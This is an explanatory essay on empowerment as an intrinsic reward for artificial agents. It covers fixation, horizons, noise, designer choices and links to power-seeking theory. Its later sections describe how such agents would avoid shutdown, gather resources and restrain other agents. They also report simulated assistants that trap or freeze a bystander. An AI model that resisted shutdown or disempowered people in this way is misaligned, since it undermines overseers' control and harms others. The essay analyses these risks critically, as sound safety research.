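This doesn't require the designer to know in advance what kind of world the agent will live in, which is an advantage over SMiRL. But an agent can raise entropy without doing anything useful. If there is a television showing random images next to the dark room, an agent that has learned to seek surprise could get a high score by sitting in front of it, and that score might make the bandit more likely to choose surprise-seeking again.

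## Where does an empowerment-maximising agent get stuck?

In the building with four rooms, the agent that maximises empowerment went to the panel with eight buttons. It would never leave, because the panel offers 3 bits of empowerment both on the first day and a year later, however often the agent has seen the eight pictures.

### Objects with many settings

Belikov suggests that an agent might get stuck on a switch with many settings, because it is easy to operate and its effects are immediate and predictable. Suppose an agent can turn a dial to any of 1,000 settings in one action. This gives it 9.97 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 2.32 on an open grid with five possible moves. The agent therefore goes to the dial, even if the dial isn't connected to anything. If it seeks potential empowerment, it then only has to stay within reach of the dial, but if it is rewarded for effective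 empowerment, it keeps turning the dial at random.

Belikov compares this to the way computer games hook some people. He thinks the problem affects every information-based reward and probably has no solution inside the agent. That seems too strong, because a reward for learning progress fades once the agent's model can predict the dial. Empowerment doesn't fade, though, so Belikov proposes changing the world instead. Every action would use some of a limited store of energy, and the agent's motors would become unreliable when it runs low. That would make outcomes harder to control, so the agent has a reason to leave the dial and recharge first. Belikov expects a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base, and outlines an experiment to test this.

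An earlier simulation suggests that an energy limit would make the agent move, but only by adding a second stop to its routine. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, put an empowerment-maximising agent in a grid with four rooms, where every step used energy and food restored it. The agent looked five steps ahead. It stood in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most positions, and repeatedly walked to the food when its energy was low and then back to the middle. This routine is useful in a robot that has to keep itself charged, but an energy limit looks like a weak cure for fixation, especially if the charger is near the dial.

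Belikov also suggests that other agents could disturb a favourite object or compete for it. But another agent can itself become a favourite object. If it answers each of 1,000 messages with a different fixed reply, sending it messages gives as much empowerment as turning the dial, and the two agents could exchange meaningless messages indefinitely.

### Keys and distant doors

An agent can also miss valuable things because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Garg and colleagues use the example of a key that opens the door to a new room. The key increases the agent's empowerment only if the horizon is long enough for the agent to get through the door.

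Suppose a corridor is nine cells long, with a wall at one end and a locked door at the other. The door leads into the middle of one side of a large open room. The agent starts in the middle of the corridor and at each step can move one cell or stay where it is, so it needs five steps to enter the room. Only its position counts as an outcome. The table compares an agent that carries the key with one that cannot get it.

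| Steps ahead | Cells reachable without the key | Cells reachable with the key | Empowerment added by the key (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 9 | 13 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 9 | 25 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 2.32 |

An agent that looks four steps ahead gains no empowerment from the key and would give it up for a gain of even a fraction of a bit. If the key is at the closed end of the corridor, an agent starting in the middle needs four steps to fetch it, eight to carry it to the last cell and one to enter the room. The key therefore makes no difference to that agent at any horizon below 13 steps.

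A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with its length. With five actions, there are about 1.2 billion sequences of 13 steps. Moreno-Bote, Ferro and Ramírez-Ruiz explain in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle (MOP) Compared* why the usual shortcut isn't available. Ordinary rewards add up, so an agent can calculate the long-term value of a state from its next reward and the value of the state that follows. Most of reinforcement learning depends on this relation, called a Bellman equation. Mutual information doesn't add up in the same way. In the earlier example of a light that comes on only if two choices differ, neither choice alone carried any information about the light, but together they carried 1 bit. Empowerment therefore has no exact Bellman equation, though there are approximations.

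An agent that learns skills can estimate empowerment further ahead. SEE, which trains one policy to measure states and another to seek them, uses a later state that is on average about 100 steps away in the robot tasks and about 20 in the game Crafter. Reaching these horizons requires approximate estimates. In their comparison, Ji and colleagues limited Mohamed and Rezende's older method to sequences of 30 steps because it was unstable.

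A horizon can also be too long. Without the key, an agent that looks eight or more steps ahead can reach all nine cells from anywhere in the corridor. Every cell then has an empowerment of 3.17 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle to a dead end. A suitable horizon depends on the size of the world, which the designer may not know.

### Twitches that count as control

In a continuous world, empowerment is infinite without noise, and with noise it depends on how finely the agent can tell outcomes apart. Belikov considers an agent whose next state is its action plus some noise, where both are Gaussian. If the actions have a standard deviation of σ and the noise has one of N, the mutual information is

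I(A; S′) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

If σ is 1, this gives 3.33 bits when N is 0.1, 6.64 bits when N is 0.01 and 9.97 bits when N is 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in noise adds about 3.3 bits. Making the actions ten times larger adds the same amount, so the agent has a reason to move violently unless the designer limits its motors.

Empowerment here depends only on the ratio of σ to N. A robot that moves its foot by about a millimetre, with a sensor accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre, therefore has as much empowerment as one that moves its foot by about a metre, with a sensor accurate to a millimetre. Both have as much empowerment as the dial with 1,000 settings, so an agent can get a very high score by twitching.

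With a fixed number of skills, the score can't grow forever, but it can become useless in a different way. Garg and colleagues, who estimate empowerment from old recordings, use 50 skills. If neither the world nor the policy has any randomness, each skill takes the agent along a single path. As long as no two paths share a state after the start, any later state identifies the skill with certainty, even if the paths are a hair's breadth apart. The mutual information is then

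I = γ log₂ K

K is the number of skills, and γ is the probability that the randomly chosen moment is later than the present. With 50 skills and γ = 0.99, this is 5.59 bits. A dead end where the skills can barely diverge gets the same score as a junction where they lead to different parts of the maze, so the map of scores is flat. One of the older estimators that Garg and colleagues adapted reached its maximum almost everywhere.

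Their remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the skills' actions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each skill then produces a distribution of paths, and two distributions overlap if the skills lead to nearby places. The drawback is that the designer, by choosing the amount of noise, decides how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. Garg and colleagues varied the standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.1 and found that the estimate hardly changed. This is reassuring but slightly odd, because less noise should bring the estimate closer to its maximum. A possible explanation is that their network already represents each skill's future as a distribution of fixed width, which blurs nearby paths regardless of how much noise is added.

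Ji and colleagues ran into the problem with their four-legged ant. The strict version of SEE's classifier was trained only on pairs of states that began where a skill began. It failed when all 42 measurements counted as outcomes, because it learned to recognise skills from tiny movements. The mutual information was high, but the seeking policy barely moved, despite the noise in the classifier's inputs. This is a difficulty for the theory because the version that failed is the one that follows the definition of empowerment.

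### How much does the designer decide?

The remaining remedy for trivial control is to choose which variables count. Ji and colleagues did this in three of their four tasks.

| Task | Variables that count as outcomes | Standard deviation of the noise added to them |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in an arena | All 42 measurements | 0.05 |
| Ant with a ball | The ball's 2 coordinates | 0.05 |
| Gripper with three cubes | The cubes' 9 coordinates | 0.01 |
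| Crafter | The 12 numbers in the inventory, out of 1,345 | None |

The strict classifier that failed with 42 variables produced sensible behaviour in the ball and cube tasks, where the robot got no reward for just moving its own joints. Choosing the variables therefore seems to work, but it also does part of the job of a task reward. If only the ball counts, the agent is directed to play with the ball, though not to kick it anywhere in particular. The experiment is also a weak test of finding the ball, because the ball started at the centre of the arena and the ant started nearby. The choice of variables left more for the agent to discover in Crafter, where it still had to work out how to make tools.

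The designers also used their own idea of good behaviour to judge the results. A high score might come from trivial movements, so Ji and colleagues measured how close the robots came to the centre, the ball or the cubes, and how many achievements the Crafter agent unlocked.

Empowerment has always required a choice about what the agent should try to influence. Klyubin and colleagues left that choice to the agent's sensors, but somebody has to choose a robot's sensors. The drive has no preferred outcome, but it does have a list of things worth influencing, which for an artificial agent comes from the designer.

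Some such list is probably unavoidable if the agent is meant to be useful later. Ji and colleagues prove that even in a world with finitely many states, a highly empowered state may give an agent no ability to adapt to later tasks if some kinds of task are much more likely than others. The dial with 1,000 settings is an extreme case because it doesn't help at all if no task ever involves a dial. A designer who knows the likely tasks can leave the dial out, but might also leave out something that turns out to matter.

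### Options that the agent never uses

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with eight one-way doors, each leading to a different room that it can never leave and where it can do nothing. It has nine possible outcomes, including staying in the hall, so its empowerment there is 3.17 bits. In every room its empowerment is zero. The agent therefore stays in the hall forever and never uses the doors that give it its empowerment, even if one of the rooms contains what its owner needs.

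SEE's designers describe its two policies as accruing empowerment and then spending it. The seeking policy stays in the empowered place it has found. The agent starts using its options only because the designers programmed control to pass to the skill policy after 100 steps.

One remedy is Garg and colleagues' bonus, which an agent doesn't lose by leaving a junction. They also reduced the weight of the bonus to zero over the first half of training, which worked better than keeping the weight constant. This is sensible for an agent that has goals to reach, but an agent without goals would have no particular reason to leave the junction, even though it would be free to.

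### Rewarding variety instead of control

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an alternative that makes using options the whole point. Their maximum occupancy principle, introduced earlier as a reward for varied behaviour and varied consequences, tells an agent to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as it can. They start by assuming that an agent occupies more new ground by taking an improbable path than a probable one. If the gain also has to change smoothly with probability and add up over successive parts of a path, the only possible measure is a multiple of −log p, where p is the path's probability. The agent then maximises

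V(s) = average of Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, A)]

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes distant steps count for less, and α and β weight the variety of actions and of their consequences. Unlike empowerment, this quantity has a Bellman equation, so the agent can take a very long future into account. If β is zero and the world has no randomness, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(γV(s′)/α)

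The agent keeps trying all its actions, but favours those that lead to states with a richer future, so it tends to avoid death.

In the hall with one-way doors, with α = 1 and γ = 0.98, the occupancy agent has an 8.7% chance of leaving at each step. It goes through a door after about 12 steps on average, and is then stuck in a room where it can do nothing. The empowerment agent never leaves the hall, because leaving would take away its options.

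Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested agents in more forgiving worlds. In the four-room grid, the empowerment agent visited only a small part of the grid, while the occupancy agent entered all four rooms and, unless the food provided little energy, visited every position at least once. In a separate test, the agent was a mouse that had to lure a cat around an obstacle to reach its food. The occupancy agent circled almost equally often in both directions, while an agent rewarded only for surviving went clockwise in up to 90% of cases.

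The occupancy agent's behaviour was varied, but it headed straight for food when its energy was low. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) measured this change in another grid using the entropy of the agent's policy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices over many actions. The entropy was highest when the agent was well fed. With 15 units of energy or fewer, its choices were about as concentrated as an empowerment agent's.

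Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared the drives on a cart with a pole, where an episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side. The empowerment agent held it upright with small corrections, and the little variation in its behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment.

These results show that empowerment doesn't keep behaviour varied, but some of the difference between the agents may come from how far ahead they look. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead in the grid and three with the pole, while the occupancy agent took its whole discounted future into account. The comparison also favours the occupancy agent because variety is exactly what it maximises. Someone who wants a balanced pole would prefer the empowerment agent's predictable behaviour.

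The occupancy drive also brings back the problem with noise. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent moved at random whatever it did, agents with a larger β spent more time there. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food in the noisy room. With the cart, a larger β drew the agent to the noisy half of the track, which could considerably shorten its life. Setting β to zero removes the attraction, but the agent is still rewarded for pressing buttons that do nothing.

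### Control is not knowledge

Neither drive rewards an agent for finding things out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) illustrates this for the occupancy drive with a five-state world. An unknown bit determines how the world works, and the agent acts only once. If it chooses "read", it moves to a state that reveals the bit. If it chooses "noise", it moves at random to one of two other states that reveal nothing.

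Reading has only one possible outcome in each version of the world, so its outcome has zero entropy, while the outcome of noise has 1 bit. With α and β equal, the occupancy agent chooses noise two-thirds of the time. An empowerment agent has no preference, because it has no control after either choice. An agent rewarded for learning how the world works would choose to read.

A natural remedy is to add a reward for learning progress to empowerment. Belikov argues that intrinsic rewards can make up for one another's weaknesses, and these two seem well matched. Learning progress gives the agent a reason to investigate places it doesn't understand, and empowerment gives it something to do once it understands them. But the designer has to choose their weights. Suppose an unexplored corridor offers 2 bits of learning progress per step and no control that the agent knows of. The dial offers 9.97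 bits of empowerment, so learning progress would need about five times the weight of empowerment to draw the agent away. The reward for learning progress also shrinks as the agent learns the corridor, and if the agent finds nothing there that gives it more control than the dial, it goes back to the dial.

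## Is maximising empowerment a form of power-seeking?

An agent that keeps returning to a useless dial is only a nuisance to its designer, but the same preference for control could be dangerous if the agent controlled something people depend on. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have long worried that capable machines will seek power, and empowerment rewards an agent for something that sounds very similar. How similar the two are depends on what we mean by power.

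### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and they score a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

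Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from state s under R, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent stuck in one end state receives that state's reward forever. This reward is 1/2 on average, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead step into any of three end states and stay there, it picks the one with the highest reward. The largest of the three rewards is 3/4 on average, so its POWER is 3/4. Its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, compared with zero when it is stuck in one end state.

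| End states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

Empowerment and POWER both rise with the number of options, but POWER can never exceed 1 here. Going from 10 options to 1,000 adds only 0.09 to POWER, because the best of 10 is usually almost as good as the best of 1,000. The same change adds 6.64 bits of empowerment, twice as much as going from 1 option to 10.

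Both measures also assume that the agent makes the best use of its position. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that this person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. Under this version, an agent gains power by learning. The difference between the two versions is much like that between potential and effective empowerment.

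### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The paper's main results concern optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or walk to a place with two rooms and stay in either one. If being off has a reward of 3 and the rooms have rewards of 2 and 1, the agent should switch itself off. There are six ways to distribute these rewards among the three end states, and being off gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, a far-sighted agent should stay on. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, staying on is best in 1,000 out of every 1,001 ways to distribute the rewards.

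Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, with the states relabelled. Then, among the reward functions made by shuffling which state gets which reward, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. A permanent shutdown is a single outcome, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

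The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is already optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. "Most" gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, although designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and state that they haven't proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power, only conjectured that it would gather resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the same theory and extends it from optimal policies to learned ones.

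### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

The two measures can differ widely when nobody cares about the outcomes. If every setting of the 1,000-setting dial has its own random reward, the dial gives a POWER of 0.999. If every reward function gives all the settings the same reward, turning the dial can't improve anything, so the POWER is 1/2, the same as for a single end state. Empowerment is 9.97 bits in both cases. POWER is low for the dial only if whoever chooses the reward functions already knows that the settings don't matter.

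*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives a sharper example, using a different measure of the ability to attain goals. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface blocks all four goals but offers seven switches. At each step, the person can flip any one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals and do nothing else. It allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or never reach any. Empowerment is therefore higher with the interface that makes every goal impossible.

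The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome is a possible goal, so there are no useless switches. Even there, the ranking of states by empowerment had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the ranking by ability to attain goals, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly four out of five pairs of states.

Turner and colleagues raise a different objection, that empowerment ignores what happens along the way. Suppose an agent walks down one of two corridors and leaves by one of two exits. In one building, each corridor leads to its own exit, and in another, both corridors lead to both exits. The second building offers more choice, but empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether measured one step ahead or two, because the agent can be in either corridor after one step and at either exit after two. POWER is higher in the second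 building because the agent can pick the better corridor and the better exit independently. Counting whole histories instead of final states, as in the switches example, solves this problem but not the one with the dial.

### A means for most agents, the goal for this one

For an agent with a task, power is useful only as a means, so the agent should seek it only when the benefit to the task outweighs the effort. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. The state with less POWER is the better choice for two-thirds of reward functions. An agent that maximises empowerment would always choose the state with more long-run options, provided its horizon was long enough to include them.

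An agent with a task also reaches a point where it has enough power. If it has four possible goals, it needs a channel that carries 2 bits to act on whichever goal it has, and more capacity doesn't help it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* describes maximising information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities. An agent has to act unpredictably to send as much information as possible through its actions, whereas an agent that knows its goal can take the best action each time.

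Maximising empowerment is therefore power-seeking in a more literal sense than the behaviour that Turner and colleagues describe. The agent seeks control whether or not it has any use for it, and no amount is enough. For the same reason, it doesn't use its power to pursue any other goal. The agent in the hall with eight one-way doors, for example, never went through any of them. A paperclip-making machine, the stock example of a dangerous AI, would eventually use its power to make paperclips, whereas the danger from an empowerment maximiser would have to come from how it gains and protects its control.

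### Do the philosophers' doubts still apply?

The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, help with a very wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often conflate three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the claim an argument about catastrophe needs.

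Thorstad argues that an agent may not seek power even when power would help it achieve its goals. He says more money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection applies when a designer adds empowerment as a small bonus to a task reward, as Garg and colleagues did, but not when empowerment is the agent's entire reward, because the agent then has nothing to weigh against control.

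The claim that maximising empowerment would lead to catastrophe still needs an argument, because the definition of empowerment doesn't imply that an agent has the most control when people have none. Whether this is true depends on which outcomes count, how far ahead the agent looks and what it can do.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave with its actual rewards by shuffling them. This is a serious problem for an argument about unknown goals, but it doesn't apply here, because the designer has told us the reward.

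One of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it can do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could neutralise an agent by teaching it about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, but this would mean that counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

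An agent that maximises empowerment would go to Dreamland, because it counts distinguishable states whether or not they matter. If Dreamland had 1,000 states, each reachable from any other in one step, it would offer 9.97 bits of empowerment. The fixation on dials would then work as a safety measure only while nothing outside offered more, and the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from closing Dreamland. The safety measure also requires the one-way door, because if the agent could play with a toy without giving up the rest of the world, the toy's empowerment would add to what it already had.

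Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He concludes that the idea contains some truth but may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, suppose one option gives an agent a sure choice between two outcomes, and another lets it try for any of twenty, with a 50% chance of getting the one it chose and otherwise getting one of the other nineteen at random. An agent that wants one particular outcome would usually prefer the second option, while one that only wants to avoid a single disastrous outcome would usually prefer the first.

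Empowerment always ranks the agent's choices. The sure choice is worth 1 bit and the unreliable one 1.20 bits, so the agent takes the unreliable one. We can predict this without knowing the agent's final goals, as long as we know its horizon and which outcomes it counts. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent with empowerment as its reward prefers control whether or not it has such a chance, though the harm it could do depends on that chance.

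He also notes that the argument for catastrophe needs the premise that it is hard to be confident that designers have removed a tendency to seek power. A designer who rewards empowerment has put that tendency in deliberately. Rewarding empowerment does not make it any easier to establish the other main premise, that a superhuman agent which values power would be catastrophically dangerous.

### Staying on, gathering resources and managing others

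Being shut down reduces an agent's empowerment to zero, just as being killed by a predator does. Suppose an agent uses the panel with eight buttons, but one time in ten somebody switches the agent off before its press takes effect. Its empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.7, and disabling the switch would restore the other 0.3 bits. If only the agent could switch itself off, it would have nine possible outcomes instead of eight, which raises its empowerment to 3.17 bits. The agent therefore benefits from having this switch, but would never press it because doing so would reduce its empowerment to zero.

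Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown covers most reward functions. When the reward is empowerment, the incentive to avoid shutdown follows directly from the reward, if the shutdown falls within the agent's horizon. An agent that looks ten steps ahead has no reason to prevent a shutdown 100 steps away until it comes within that range.

Resources increase an agent's empowerment by letting it produce more distinguishable outcomes. An agent that can operate two independent panels at once has 6 bits of empowerment, and one that can operate ten has 30. The tenth panel adds as much empowerment as the first, whereas an agent with a task might have no use for it. The agent in Crafter that learned to collect wood and make tools fits this pattern.

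However, the number of action sequences an agent can choose from limits its empowerment. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, empowerment can't exceed 10 × log₂ 5, or 23.2 bits, no matter how much the agent owns. Once it reaches that limit, the agent can increase its empowerment only through resources that give it new actions, such as extra motors, or through a longer horizon.

Other agents can get in the way because their actions are noise in the agent's channel. In the earlier example of a Gaussian channel, a gain of 1 and a power of 3 gave 1 bit of empowerment when the noise had a variance of 1. If another agent's unpredictable actions add a further variance of 3, the empowerment is

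½ log₂(1 + 3/4) = 0.40 bits

The agent can recover the lost 0.6 bits by moving away from the other agent, restraining it or making it more predictable. Predictable behaviour doesn't act as noise, because the agent can allow for it.

However, Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce a machine's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. People who respond reliably can be as useful to an empowerment maximiser as the dial. But the argument isn't very reassuring, because it gives the agent no reason to keep people free as long as they remain responsive.

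### Agents that compete for control

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* puts several empowerment maximisers in the same world. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise and works out how to divide its limited signal power among its own channels. The program repeats this calculation for each agent in turn until none could gain by dividing its power differently. Each agent then acts to increase its own empowerment, assuming that the others do nothing.

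In the smaller experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled only the motor at its own hinge, looked 1.3 seconds ahead and counted only its own pendulum's angle as an outcome. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the other pendulum. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner.

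The larger experiment used a simulated flock of 125 agents that move at a constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are going. Without other control, they soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent could also steer to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

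In a variant with 100 agents, 99 steered to increase the empowerment of the remaining one, the leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with one another and lost their own freedom of direction.

The results fit the prediction that one agent's freedom can reduce another's control, but they are weak evidence of a drive to dominate. A lone pendulum agent also swings upright, so the stronger one may have restrained its partner only as a side effect. In the flock, where all the agents had the same abilities, none dominated the others. The agents' behaviour also depends heavily on what they sense. The paper contrasts its results with a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents tried to keep as many different future views available as possible. Those agents flocked together and moved in the same direction.

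### Would an ideal agent maximise empowerment anyway?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that an ideally intelligent agent would maximise empowerment even if its reward had nothing to do with control. Their ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable world it might be in, weighs each one in light of its experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

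Their argument uses an equation of this form:

variational empowerment = empowerment − D

D measures how far Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions differ from the optimal policy. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero, which raises the left side. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to match, maximises empowerment and will seek power for its own sake.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because reducing D only makes an estimate of control more accurate, as it does in the variational bound that learning agents use. It doesn't give the agent more control or a reason to go where it would have more. If one of the eight rooms off the hall with one-way doors contains a large reward, an ideal reward maximiser walks in and stays there with zero empowerment, even though it may predict its own actions perfectly.

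The derivation also defines empowerment as a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, but then uses the optimal policy's action probabilities. These need not give the maximum, since a policy that always takes the best action conveys no information.

Hayashi and Takahashi also argue, more modestly, that an agent often has to maintain control to collect reward. This is plausible, but it repeats the instrumental argument and has the same limits. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that their theory assumes unlimited computation and an agent that already considers the true world possible.

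### Reasons for less alarm

The agents that researchers have built give little cause for these worries. Most of them looked only a short way ahead, and the outcomes were typically defined as a joint angle, a position or the contents of an inventory. All of them acted in simulations, most of which were very small, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what a deployed system would do.

Fixation also limits the danger, since an agent fixated on a dial has no reason to take over a power station. Even an agent that had a reason to would need the ability to work out how, which the reward does not provide.

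Some of these safeguards exist only because current methods are limited, and researchers are looking for better ways to estimate empowerment, which would allow longer horizons and larger worlds. The designer can, however, deliberately keep the choice of outcomes narrow. A robot that counts only the positions of its own joints gains nothing from controlling people unless they interfere with its joints. But switching the robot off stops it from controlling any of its joints, so it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

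### Measuring control without rewarding it

Researchers can also measure empowerment in agents that were not trained to maximise it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song et al., 2025) does this for programs in which a language model acts over many turns, for example by browsing the web. Such agents are usually tested on benchmarks, which are expensive to design and cover only the tasks their designers thought of. The paper's method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from records of an agent's text interactions, without needing to know the task.

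In language games and more realistic web-browsing tasks, estimated empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance, and states and actions with high empowerment often marked pivotal moments in an agent's work. This makes the measure promising as a general test of ability and as a way to notice when an agent gains access to something important.

A high effective empowerment score is not a sign that an agent seeks power, because a competent agent with a harmless task also has clear effects on its surroundings. A low score doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, because effective empowerment covers only the control that the agent exercises. An agent could have an administrator's password, for example, and its score wouldn't rise until it used the password.

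## Is it safer for a machine to maximise people's empowerment?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown and to restrain people who get in its way. Some researchers propose applying the same measure to people instead, so that a machine is rewarded when they have more control.

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot would need a good grasp of language to apply a rule about "harm", but it can calculate empowerment from how actions affect the world. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, their proposal combined three rules of thumb, one of which was to keep the person's empowerment high. In a 2022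 forum post, Jacob Cannell argued that a machine that maximised humanity's empowerment wouldn't need to learn human values in detail, because empowerment helps with nearly all long-term goals.

Other researchers turned the idea into working assistants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. They approximated it by how much a person's final states would vary if they acted at random. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate how much a person's actions influence later states, which made the approach practical in larger worlds.

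The main attraction of maximising people's empowerment is that the machine doesn't have to guess what they want. If a box traps someone in a corner, moving it helps whether they are heading for the kitchen or the front door. In the usual alternative, called an assistance game, the machine learns a person's preferences through interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this requires a true set of preferences that the machine can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour may not reveal them.

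But a machine can keep people's options open without helping people use them. In the hall with eight one-way doors, a person would lose all their empowerment by going through any door. A machine that maximises the person's potential empowerment should therefore keep every door unlocked and persuade the person never to go through one. Choosing a career or having a child similarly closes off options, so this is a serious objection to Cannell's broader claim.

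### What happens to everyone else?

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested what happens to people the machine isn't trying to help. They simulated an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid with the user it served and a bystander. Both walked towards goals, and whenever one of them reached a goal, a new one appeared in another cell. Boxes and walls got in their way, and the assistant could move the boxes.

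One version of the assistant had the user's empowerment as its only reward, looked three steps ahead and didn't know either person's goal. Another worked towards the user's current goal. The main text says this version inferred the goal, but the appendix says it could observe it. After training, Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

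They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

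The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

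Any loss, however small, counts as disempowerment under the paper's definition, so an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%. The 96% is far above that, but the 27% and 31% suggest that the more capable empowerment-maximising assistants usually left the bystander with at least as much control as a random assistant would have. The measure is also rough, because it estimates only the effect of a person's next action and assumes everyone moves at random afterwards.

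Yang and colleagues looked at the layouts with the largest losses to see how the harm came about:

- An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. This happened when it maximised empowerment but not when it pursued the user's goal.
- An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes arranged them into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way.
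- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user had no reason to go there.
- An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby.

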